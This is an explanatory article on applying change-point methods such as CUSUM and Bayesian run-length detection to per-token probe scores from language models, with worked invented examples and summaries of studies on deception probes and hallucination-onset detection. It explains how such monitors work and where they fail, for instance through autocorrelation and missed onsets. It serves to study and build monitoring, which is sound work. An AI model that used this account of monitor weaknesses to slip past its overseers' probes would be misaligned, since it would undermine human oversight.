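# Change-point detection on probe scores across generated tokens

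## What is a probe score series, and what counts as a change point in it?

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for finding places in an ordered series of measurements where the process producing them changed. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) dates the earliest work to the 1950s. That work was for industrial quality control, for example to find when a machine began drifting out of adjustment and making parts slightly too wide.

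Language models also produce ordered series, because they generate text one piece at a time and compute a new set of internal numbers for each piece. A probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score for one property, such as whether the answer is wrong. Running the probe on every piece gives a series of scores, and we can ask, as in the factory, whether and where the series shifted.

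### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

Each round passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a token enters as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how each layer then adds two more vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on that token's vector alone. The hidden state is the vector the model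 holds for one token at one layer. After the last layer, another matrix and a normalising step turn the hidden state into the probabilities for the next token, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

The model computes the hidden state for token t after token t is in the text, and uses it to choose token t+1. So the hidden state contains some information about both the token just written and the token about to come, along with anything the model has worked out about the problem.

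### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a tool for studying what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. In the basic method, researchers run the model on examples that have a property and examples that lack it, save the hidden states at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups.

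For their deception probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran each of 306 true facts through the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once with an instruction describing it as deceptive. They cut each fact off five words before its end and gave the classifier only the hidden states from the truncated fact. Those words are identical in both runs, so any difference between the hidden states must come from the instruction. The difference need not reflect an intention to deceive, because attention can also carry forward the information that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier in the context.

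The fitted classifier consists of a weight vector w, as long as the hidden state, and a single number b. The score at token t is

s_t = w·h_t + b

where h_t is the hidden state. The dot product multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total. In logistic regression, the usual way to fit w and b, the score is a log-odds value (a logit), and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of +1 about 73%, and a score of −1 about 27%.

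*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the training objective in its common form. The fit minimises

−(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | h_i) + α‖w‖²

over N labelled examples, where y_i is the label, 0 or 1. The first term is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct labels. The second charges for large weights, which matters because with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples there is nearly always some w that separates the training data by accident.

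We can also compute w without fitting, as the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states, which takes less compute. Bajwa and Poesio tried both estimators and point out that the raw difference-of-means score is not centred on zero, so it should not be read as log-odds. This matters little for locating a change, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the change at the same token. Any alarm threshold does have to change with the scale.

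### From one score to a series

Applying the same w and b at every generated token gives a series of scores s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) call such a series a probe trajectory in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. Unlike the formula above, their probe passes the hidden states through a small nonlinear network and combines several layers. At each token, it also pools over all tokens so far by keeping the largest value in each dimension. They pool because single-token readings fluctuated too much to follow.

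Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict a model's eventual multiple-choice answer from the middle of its reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, while probes that pooled earlier tokens, learning which to weight heavily, succeeded. Single-token scores are the simplest to reason about, but for some properties they carry almost no signal, and a change-point method cannot recover a signal the probe missed. Neighbouring values in a pooled series, however, share nearly all their inputs, so they are not independent measurements.

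### The change-point model

Let θ be the change point, the first token at which the distribution of the scores differs from what it was before. The model is then

s_t follows f_0 for t < θ, and f_1 for t ≥ θ

where f_0 and f_1 are two probability distributions and θ is unknown. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set up the standard problem this way and start from the assumption that the scores are independent of each other given θ. Consecutive hidden states, which the model builds from almost the same text, put that assumption under obvious strain.

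What changes at θ is the distribution. Individual scores go up and down all the time without any change point. An invented series makes this concrete. Suppose a probe for "this answer is wrong" gives these twelve scores:

| Token | Score | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 5 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 6 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 57% |
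| 8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 11 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 12 | 2.3 | 91% |

The first six scores average −1 and the last six average +1. Take the noise to be normal with variance 1, so that f_0 is a bell curve around −1, f_1 is the same curve around +1, and θ = 7. (The scatter of the twelve scores around their two averages gives a variance of about 0.93, so the assumption is a fair one.)

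Declaring a change at the first score above zero would wrongly place it at token 2 in this example. Under f_0, a score is above zero about 16% of the time, so about one such score is expected in the first six tokens. Similarly, the score at token 11 is below zero even though it comes after the change. A cut-off of 0.25 would give the right answer, token 7, but only someone who had already seen the scores would know to pick that value, and about one score in nine under f_0 is still above it. No cut-off separates the first six scores from the last six, because the score at token 2 is higher than those at tokens 9 and 11. Change-point methods instead add up the evidence across the whole run of scores.

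Papers number change points differently. Truong and colleagues, like Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, label a change by the last point before it, so in their notation the change in this series is at 6. Xie and colleagues use the same numbering as the table.

### Kinds of change

The invented series has a shift in mean, which is the oldest and most studied kind of change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz model such a series as a signal plus noise, where the signal stays at one value, then jumps to another and stays there.

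A change point can also be a change in slope. *cpop* (2022) models the signal as a continuous line made of straight pieces, with the change points at the bends. A probe score that sits at −1 and then climbs by 0.1 per token takes twenty tokens to reach +1, the level that the invented series reaches in one. This does not strictly fit the two-distribution model, because the distribution keeps moving after θ, but θ is still the first token to depart from the old pattern.

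The variance can also change while the mean stays the same. For example, scores that had been within about a point of −1 might start varying by up to three points in either direction. A method that compares averages would miss this change. Truong and colleagues point out that the cost function, the formula that measures how uniform a stretch of the series is, determines which types of change a method can detect. The analyst chooses this function before the search, so a result of "no change" applies only to the types of change it can detect.

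A series can have more than one change point. The invented series would have two if it fell back to −1 at token 13. In a series of twelve tokens, a single change can begin at any of eleven places, but if the number of changes is free, there are 2,048 ways to cut the series, including no cut. A test for a single change can still be useful when there are several. In a simulated series with three changes, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that the expected test statistic still peaked only at true change points, but the evidence for the first change was weaker when they analysed the whole series than when they used just the first two segments.

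Change-point methods can also be online or offline. An online method runs as the tokens are generated, so its decision at token n can depend only on s_1 to s_n. An offline method runs on the complete series. Interrupting a model mid-answer requires an online method, while a researcher with saved transcripts can work offline and use the scores both before and after a suspected change.

At token 7 of the invented series, an online method sees a score of 0.3, close to the 0.2 at token 2, which did not mark a change. It has to wait for more evidence, and each token it waits adds to the detection delay. An offline method can also use the other five scores. This case is still easy because the shift is two standard deviations. Xie and colleagues plot a series whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see in the plot.

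### Signals that resemble a probe score

Much of the published work that joins change-point methods to language models uses some other signal, and results do not carry over automatically.

Next-token entropy is perhaps the easiest series to confuse with a probe score, since it also has one value per token. It measures how spread out the model's next-token distribution is, so it is low when one continuation is much more likely than the rest and high when many are plausible. It requires no training or labels. But it only measures uncertainty about the next token, so it can be low while the final answer is still undecided, for example when the model is nearly certain that the next word is "therefore". *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) applied two change-point methods to next-token entropy over the first 64 tokens of each response. On questions that its entropy-based rule assigned to step-by-step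 reasoning, one of the methods put the median change between tokens 9 and 28, depending on the model. On questions assigned to a direct answer, the medians were between 33 and 38, close to the middle of the window and therefore near where pure noise would put them. The analysis did not take into account whether the answers were correct.

Forced answering measures the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues cut the reasoning short at a chosen step, prompt the model to pick one of four options immediately, and record the probability of each. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, append a phrase such as "The answer is" after every reasoning step and compute the entropy of the resulting answer. They then state the same two-distribution model as above, with this answer entropy in place of s_t. They take only one measurement per step, and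 each step contains many tokens, so a change point identifies the step but not the exact token. The measurement also comes from a continuation that the model would not have written unprompted. Producing that continuation gives the model a few extra rounds of computation to combine its earlier work, which a probe on one hidden state does not.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) instead tracks how the distribution of final outcomes shifts along one generated text when the model resamples the rest from successive points. It then runs a Bayesian change-point model on the result.

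Some detectors use nothing but the text. *LA-CPD* (2026) looks for the places where a document passes between human and machine authorship. For each token it takes the log-probability that a scoring model gives to the word actually present, subtracts the value expected at that position, and divides by the standard deviation. This looks like an internal measurement because a language model computes it. But that model is only a reader of the finished document, and the hidden states of whoever wrote it never enter. (The human authors have none.)

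Boppana and colleagues compared how well their probes, forced answering, and a second language model that read the reasoning text could predict the eventual answer from the same reasoning. They tested the open models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark that relies on recall, the probes and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the second model reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. These results are averages over many questions, so they do not locate a change in any single response, but they make it risky to treat a shift in the text as a proxy for a shift in the hidden states.

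### Where a break can come from

A break is a change point that a method reports, whether or not a real one exists. Even when the scores did shift, say at token 7 of the invented series, the shift has three possible causes. The model's computation may have changed, for example because a check of an earlier step turned up an error. The text may have changed, for example from algebra to prose or with the appearance of the word "wait", and the hidden states changed with the wording while the answer stayed the same. Or the probe may be responsible, because its weights respond to something that only accompanied the property in the training data, or because it is now applied to kinds of tokens that were absent from that data. All three can produce the same twelve numbers, and telling them apart takes further experiments on the text, the probe and the model.

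## How does CUSUM detect a change while tokens are being generated?

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence that the scores have changed and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection. Each new token requires one addition and one comparison, so CUSUM can run alongside a language model with almost no extra computation.

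Factories already had a simpler tool, the Shewhart chart, which compares each measurement with a fixed limit and ignores earlier measurements. Applying a fixed threshold to the probe score at every token is the same method. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart has the best possible chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. But ignoring earlier scores discards most of the evidence for a small change, such as a hundred slightly high scores in a row, none of them remarkable alone.

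### Page's rule

For a single score x, the evidence of a change is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = log( f_1(x) / f_0(x) )

which is positive when x is more probable after the change than before it. For the two bell curves of the invented series, it works out as (x+1)²/2 − (x−1)²/2, which is simply 2x.

If the scores are independent, the evidence from several tokens adds up. Suppose the change came at token k. The scores before k have the same distribution as they would with no change, so they cancel out of the comparison and leave the sum ℓ(s_k) + … + ℓ(s_t). Since k is unknown, Page's rule uses the k that gives the largest sum.

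There is no need to search through every k again at each token. If the best sum so far is positive, it is worth keeping, and the new ratio goes on top. If the total falls below zero, it is better to drop it and start afresh. This gives the recursion

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ(s_t)), with S_0 = 0

and an alarm at the first token where S_t ≥ h. (The capital S is the CUSUM statistic and the small s is the probe score.)

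CUSUM needs the reset at zero because ℓ is negative on average before the change. Without the reset, the running sum would tend to fall as the response went on, and a late change would go undetected until the sum had made up the whole deficit. The table shows the sum with and without the reset on the invented series, where the change is at token 7.

| Token | Score | ℓ = 2 × score | Plain sum | S_t |
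|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −3.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −6.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −7.0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.9 | −3.8 | −10.8 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −12.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −11.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | −8.2 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −8.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.8 | −4.2 | 7.8 |
| 11 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −4.6 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

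With h = ln 100 (about 4.6), the alarm comes at token 10. The plain sum has only climbed back to zero by token 12. The high score at token 2, which would have caused a false alarm with a cut-off at zero, adds 0.4 to the statistic, and the next score cancels that increase.

The alarm token is where the evidence became sufficient, not an estimate of where the change happened. The best estimate of the change point is the token after the last reset, which here is correctly token 7. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this to models whose weights are stored at reduced precision. After an alarm, its controller goes back to 64 tokens before the most recent reset, as a safety margin, and deletes the text from there on so that the model can regenerate it. The controller monitors a weighted sum of next-token entropy,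 token log-probabilities and measures of repetition, averaged over 64-token windows, rather than a probe score.

### How often does it raise a false alarm?

The usual measure is the average run length to false alarm, ARL0, the mean number of tokens before the detector fires when nothing has changed. For CUSUM with the correct f_0 and independent scores,

ARL0 ≥ e^h

so h = ln 100 guarantees at least 100 tokens between false alarms on average.

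We can see why by considering a gambling game. At every token, a gambler adds one coin to the pot, and the whole pot is then multiplied by that token's likelihood ratio, f_1/f_0. When nothing has changed, this ratio averages 1, because averaging over f_0 cancels the denominator and leaves the total area under f_1, which is 1. The game is therefore fair, and after n tokens the pot is worth n coins on average. If the gambler stops when the pot reaches e^h, the average pot at that point is at least e^h. In a fair game, the average number of coins put in must equal the average pot. Since the gambler puts in one coin per token, the average wait is at least e^h tokens.

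CUSUM tracks the value of the single best coin in that pot, on a log scale. One coin cannot be worth more than the whole pot, so CUSUM never fires before the gambler stops, and the same bound applies to it. The pot's value is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which is also a well-known detector. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) use the fair-game argument to set its threshold in *Quickest Change Detection*. On the invented series, the pot passes 100 at token 9, one token before CUSUM fires.

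The bound underestimates ARL0 because the statistic usually overshoots the threshold when it triggers an alarm, as at token 10, where it jumps from 4.0 to 7.8. A standard correction for this overshoot gives an ARL0 of about 500 tokens in the example. Anyone with enough responses known to contain no change can measure ARL0 directly and use a lower threshold.

### How long does it take to detect a change?

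After the change, the log-likelihood ratio is positive on average. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f_0 to f_1, written D(f_1‖f_0), which measures how much evidence one post-change score provides. The unit is the nat, the natural-log counterpart of the bit. In the example, D is the average of 2x when x is centred on +1, which is 2 nats. If the statistic starts at zero and gains D per token, it needs about h/D tokens to reach the threshold. With h = ln ARL0, the delay is roughly

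ln(ARL0) / D(f_1‖f_0)

For the example, this gives 4.6/2 = 2.3 tokens, while the actual delay is three. The formula becomes accurate only as ARL0 grows large, and the delay in a single run of twelve scores can easily differ from it by a token. Gary Lorden's original definition of delay includes the alarm token, so by that count the delay here would be four.

Lorden proved in 1971 that no online method can do better than this formula in the limit of rare false alarms. In general, no single rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point, so he compared rules by their worst-case delay over all change points and all possible earlier scores. His proof relied on the optimality of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios to decide between two fixed distributions. On average, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations. CUSUM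 can be seen as Wald's test restarted each time the total falls to zero. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any false-alarm rate.

The worst case sounds too pessimistic, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes an alternative by Moshe Pollak that averages over the earlier scores instead. For CUSUM, the two criteria give the same number. The statistic cannot go below zero, and any positive total when the change arrives gives it a head start, so the delay is longest when the statistic is at zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that a simulation can therefore find the worst-case delay by starting the series with the change already in place.

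For normal scores with equal variance, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so halving the shift makes detection take about four times as long. Accumulating scores helps more when the shift is small. If CUSUM and a single-score threshold both have an ARL0 of 500, standard approximations give an average delay of about two tokens for CUSUM and four for the threshold at the two-standard-deviation shift in the example. At a shift of half a standard deviation, the delays are about 25 and 115 tokens.

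### When the distributions are unknown

Someone running a probe on a new model rarely knows f_1, the distribution of scores after the change. A wrong f_1 slows detection, but the guarantee that ARL0 ≥ e^h still holds as long as f_0 is right, because the likelihood ratio f_1/f_0 has an expected value of 1 under f_0 whatever f_1 is.

The simplest solution is to design for the smallest shift worth detecting. For normally distributed scores, the log-likelihood ratio is a positive constant times (x − k), where k, which quality-control textbooks call the reference value, is halfway between the mean before the change and the assumed mean after it. In the example, k = 0. To detect a rise from −1 to just 0, an analyst would set k = −0.5, and the increment would be x + 0.5. This version also raises an alarm at token 10 on the invented series. But if the true later mean is below k, as it would be after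 a rise from −1 to −0.4 with k = 0, the statistic keeps drifting downwards after the change, and any alarm will be due to chance.

The generalized likelihood ratio instead estimates the later distribution from the data. For each possible starting token, it fits the later mean as the average of the scores from that token on, computes the evidence with that fitted value, and keeps the largest result. With unit-variance normals and an earlier mean of −1, the evidence from m scores with average x̄ is m(x̄ + 1)²/2. At token 10 of the invented series, the best start is token 7, the fitted mean is 0.975 and the evidence is 7.8, almost identical to CUSUM's. Fitting the mean inflates the evidence, because the fitted value always fits the data at least as well as the true one, so the threshold e^h no longer has its false-alarm guarantee. The calculation also has no simple recursion, so the work per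 token increases as the response grows, unless the analyst restricts it to a recent window. A mixture rule, which averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible later means, keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but its work per token grows in the same way.

Errors in f_0 are more dangerous. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that the average increment before the change must be negative so that the statistic restarts and the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold. Suppose the probe's scores average −1 on the arithmetic questions used for calibration but +0.1 on legal ones. With k = 0, the statistic would drift upwards through every legal answer and repeatedly raise false alarms. The same can happen within one response if scores drift with position. The re-decoding controller for quantized models addresses this by comparing each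 window only with reference windows from the same part of a response.

Some detectors assume less about f_0. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) monitors generation for degenerate loops, using an alarm score between 0 and 1 that combines verbatim repetition with spikes in next-token entropy. It assumes only that, while generation is healthy, each token's expected alarm score, given everything before it, stays below a fixed value. The detector uses this bound to construct a bet with no expected profit while generation is healthy. It then takes the log of the winnings and floors it at zero, as CUSUM does. Because the assumption is conditional on the past, the scores need not be independent.

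A logistic regression probe fitted on equal numbers of examples from the two classes directly estimates the log-likelihood ratio of the hidden state, so CUSUM can use the probe's logit minus a suitable k as its increment. If the logit is off by a constant factor, only the threshold has to change, as with any rescaled score.

### The offline statistic with the same name

Papers on offline analysis use "CUSUM" for something else. Given a complete series of n scores, this statistic compares the average before a split with the average after it:

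C_t = √( t(n − t)/n ) × |mean of s_1…s_t − mean of s_{t+1}…s_n|

The square root corrects for the extra noise in averages of few scores. For the invented series, C_t is largest when the split comes after token 6, where the averages are −1 and +1, so C_t is √3 × 2, or about 3.5.

If someone had chosen that split in advance, 3.5 standard deviations would be strong evidence of a change, but taking the largest of eleven values makes a high number more likely by chance. *Change-Point Problems* (2011) notes that the usual chi-square theory for likelihood ratios fails here because the split point is not a continuous parameter. A paper that reports "a CUSUM test" could mean either a detector that can run live or a test that needs the finished transcript, and readers need the formula to tell which.

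### Itkin's test on hallucinations

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of these quantities on generated text. It measures how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. The test set has 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. Of these responses, 943 contain at least one such span, and the change point is the first marked token.

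For each token, Itkin computed 33 features, consisting of text statistics, entailment measures from a language-inference model and the generator's log-probabilities, and trained several classifiers to turn them into a score. Because this was not a probe score, the study is relevant to how detectors behave when their scores are noisy, but it provides no direct evidence about hidden states.

To compare the detectors fairly, he joined the clean responses into one long stream and adjusted the thresholds until all the detectors had the same ARL0. He then measured the delay on the responses with hallucinations, counting an alarm before the onset as a miss. The table gives each detector's average delay in tokens for the onsets it caught, with the share of onsets it caught in brackets.

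| Detector | ARL0 = 50 | ARL0 = 100 | ARL0 = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |

The recurrent network reads the features in order and carries information forward from earlier tokens. Itkin broke down its speed advantage at ARL0 = 100 and found that most of it came from using a nonlinear score, rather than from this memory or CUSUM. The fastest detector was 19.3 tokens faster than the slowest. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one that still looked at a single token saved 12.9 of those tokens. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score saved another 4.5 (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1), and moving to the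 recurrent network saved 1.9, which was within the noise. When he retrained everything with five random seeds, the saving from CUSUM persisted, averaging 3.4 tokens.

For probe scores, this suggests improving the probe before refining the detector. A bad score can also make CUSUM perform poorly. Itkin tried a textbook version that modelled all 33 features as independent normal variables, and its delay was about 41 tokens, longer than that of the linear score without accumulation.

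#### The gap to the theoretical minimum

Using the same normal model, Itkin estimated the divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens at about 3.5 nats. Lorden's formula then gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. A second estimate that did not assume normality gave 1.6. The best detector had a delay of 11.5 tokens on the onsets it caught, about nine times the 1.3-token minimum.

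Itkin attributes most of this gap to the score. The recurrent network's score provided only 0.78 nats of useful evidence per token, which corresponds to a delay of 5.9 tokens, 4.5 times the minimum. Rescaling the score cannot increase the evidence per token, and a more flexible recalibration raised it only to 0.87 nats. Itkin concludes that better features would help most, but one of his experiments suggests that this improvement may be hard to achieve. He added a feature based on whether resampled answers contradicted each sentence, which he estimated carried an extra 0.83 nats, but the retrained detector was no faster.

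The remaining factor of two is related to autocorrelation. On clean text, neighbouring values of the score had a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation took about 22 tokens to fade. The e^h rule assumes independent scores, for which raising the threshold by about 1 should multiply the time between false alarms by e, or 2.7. On Itkin's fitted curve, the same increase required raising the threshold by about 23. The standard correction for dependent data overestimated the delay instead, at 126 tokens, because it assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation takes to fade. Since neither formula worked, anyone running CUSUM on an autocorrelated probe score should set the threshold by measuring false alarms on clean responses, as Itkin did.

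#### What the delays leave out

At ARL0 = 100, the detectors in the table caught between 24% and 40% of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response, every detector's average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, and most of the difference between detectors disappeared.

Some catches may be due to chance, because any alarm after the onset counts as a catch, even if it has nothing to do with the hallucination. Consider a 120-token response with an onset at token 60, and an alarm that goes off at random once every 100 tokens on average. About 55% of the time, the alarm would not go off before the onset, and in nearly half of those cases it would go off before the response ended. It would therefore catch about 25% of hallucinations, with an average delay of 27 tokens. This is a rough estimate, since real responses vary in length and in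 where the onset falls, but the linear detector's 31% catch rate and 30.8-token delay are close to it. The recurrent network's 11.5-token delay is harder to explain by chance.

Hallucinated spans also averaged only about 11 tokens, and the scores often changed back before the alarm. The two-distribution model assumes that they stay changed after θ. Itkin studied only the first onset in each response, not how to restart the detector after a span ends. All the figures come from one corpus, so delays could be quite different for another kind of text.

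#### Per token or per response?

An ARL0 of 100 means a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, not per response. Itkin's responses had about 120 tokens each. If every token independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean response of that length has a 70% chance of at least one. Lowering the rate to 1% per response requires a per-token rate of about 1 in 10,000.

In theory, the extra strictness adds little delay, because delay grows only with the logarithm of ARL0. Raising ARL0 from 100 to 10,000 doubles the threshold h from 4.6 to 9.2 and, on the invented series, moves the alarm from token 10 to token 12. The added delay could be far longer with autocorrelated scores, and Itkin's published results stop at an ARL0 of 200. Long reasoning requires an even higher ARL0, because in a response of 10,000 tokens, a detector with an ARL0 of 10,000 has roughly a 63% chance of firing when nothing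 has changed.

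## What does Bayesian change-point detection add?

Bayesian change-point detection computes the probability that a change has happened and a range of tokens at which it may have begun, neither of which a CUSUM alarm provides. It also doesn't need the scores' mean before and after the change in advance, because it starts from a prior distribution over the values a segment's mean might take and updates it using the scores. The analyst also has to supply a prior on how often changes occur, and in a short or noisy series this prior can determine whether the method finds a change.

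### The run-length algorithm

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents the standard online method. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu reached the same idea independently. The algorithm tracks only the most recent change point instead of comparing every possible set of change points. It does this through the run length r_t, the number of scores in the current segment at token t.

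For each possible run length r, the algorithm stores a weight W_t(r), the joint probability of that run length and all the scores so far. When a new score s_t arrives, it does the following:

1. For each r, it computes the predictive probability π_t(r), which is how probable s_t is given the last r scores.
2. It lets each run grow by one token, multiplying the weight by π_t(r) and by 1 − H, the chance that no change occurs here.
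3. It sends the remaining share, H, of every weight to run length zero.
4. It divides all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities.
5. It adds s_t to each run's count and sum, ready for the next prediction.

As a recursion, steps 2 and 3 are

W_t(r + 1) = W_{t−1}(r) · π_t(r) · (1 − H)

W_t(0) = H · Σ_r W_{t−1}(r) · π_t(r)

H is the hazard, the prior probability that a change occurs at a given token. It can depend on how long the current segment has lasted. If segment lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is 1/λ at every token. The examples below use this constant hazard.

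In Adams and MacKay's version, a run length of zero means that s_t was the last score of its segment and the next score will start a new one. No score from the new segment has arrived yet, so with a constant hazard H, the posterior probability of run length zero is exactly H whatever the scores are. A plot of this reset probability is therefore flat and can't reveal a change. Evidence of a change appears a few tokens later, as posterior probability on short run lengths.

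The number of run lengths increases by one per token, so the work per token grows linearly and the work for a whole response grows with the square of its length. A response of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million small updates. Adams and MacKay reduce this by discarding the tail of the run-length distribution when its total probability falls below a threshold such as 10^−4. The average number of updates per token is then close to the expected run length, though the worst case is still linear. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) instead uses a resampling step from Fearnhead and Liu, which caps memory. The extra computation matters little for a single probe, since a model with eight billion weights already performs more than ten billion operations per token. It could matter when monitoring thousands of series at once.

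### The invented series again

Take the twelve scores from before, with noise variance 1, and give each segment's mean a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4. After r scores that add up to S, the prediction for the next score is a normal distribution with

mean 4S/(4r + 1) and variance 1 + 4/(4r + 1)

A new segment has no scores yet, so its first prediction is 0 with a variance of 5. The table compares the hypothesis of no change with the hypothesis of a single change at token 7. Both make the same predictions for the first six tokens. The ratio is each score's probability under the change hypothesis divided by its probability under no change.

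| Token | Score | Predicted mean, no change | Predicted mean, change at 7 | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.3 | −0.96 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.6 | −0.79 | 0.24 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.50 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 5.7 | 27 |
| 11 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 15 |
| 12 | 2.3 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 5.9 | 89 |

The final product, 89, is the Bayes factor for a change at token 7, and its natural log is about 4.5. CUSUM's total on the same series was 12.0, which is much stronger evidence on the same log scale, because CUSUM was given the two means, −1 and +1. Here both means have to be estimated under the change hypothesis, while the no-change hypothesis can fit the data less badly by having its estimated mean move towards the middle of the data.

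The width of the prior also matters. With a variance of 100 instead of 4, the Bayes factor drops to 23, because the wider prior spreads the new segment's first prediction over many values that never occur. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) note in *Bagel* that the prior on the size of the change has to be a proper distribution, or the probability of a change is not well defined. A prior that treats every possible size as equally likely therefore can't be used.

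### How far the hazard decides the verdict

The posterior odds of a change at token 7, against no change, are the Bayes factor times the prior odds:

89 × H/(1 − H)

At a hazard of 1/100, the odds are about 0.9, slightly worse than even. Raising the hazard to 1/10, with the same scores and the rest of the model unchanged, raises the odds to about 10, or a probability of 91%.

Neither hazard is obviously right for a probe score. Adams and MacKay set theirs by hand, at 1/250 for measurements from a well and for daily stock returns, and at 1/1,000 for weekly counts of mining disasters. Labelled data can provide a better estimate. In Itkin's collection, the share of responses with a hallucination and the average response length imply a hazard of roughly 1/280 for the first onset. With that hazard, the odds for token 7 would be about 0.3. A constant hazard also implies more changes in longer responses.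 At 1/100, the prior implies about a hundred changes in 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which few people would consider plausible.

The hazard matters less to someone who only wants an alarm. Yang and colleagues hold the prior probability of a change constant over time and tune the alarm threshold on series without a change, so a different prior probability changes the threshold but not the detector. With every change time equally likely, their statistic is also close to Shiryaev–Roberts, the gambler's pot already described in the discussion of CUSUM. The hazard has to be right only for someone who wants to read the output as a probability. A posterior of 95% implies a 5% false-alarm rate only if the priors and the noise model are both correct.

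### Whether and where

The posterior is more informative when it covers every possible change time. If we allow at most one change in the invented series, the probability of a change somewhere is 68% at a hazard of 1/100 and 96% at 1/10. So a change at some token is more likely than not even at the lower hazard, although a change at token 7 is slightly less likely than no change.

Given that there was a change, the probability that it occurred at token 7 is 42%, compared with 28% for token 8, 16% for token 6 and 14% for all other tokens combined. These figures do not depend on the hazard, because it multiplies the weight of every location by the same factor. This distribution over locations is arguably the most useful thing the method adds for probe scores. Suppose the word "wait" appears at token 8. The posterior does not support concluding that the hidden state moved before the word, since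 token 8 is about two-thirds as probable as token 7. A method that reports only the best location would give token 7 and omit this uncertainty.

### Autocorrelated scores

All of these probabilities assume that scores within a segment are independent. If every score in the series appeared twice, giving 24 scores with no new information, the algorithm would count the copies as new evidence. The Bayes factor for a change in the middle would rise from 89 to about 26,000. At a hazard of 1/100, the odds would go from slightly worse than even to about 260 to 1. The location would also look more certain than it is. Real probe scores can come close to this duplication when they are pooled.

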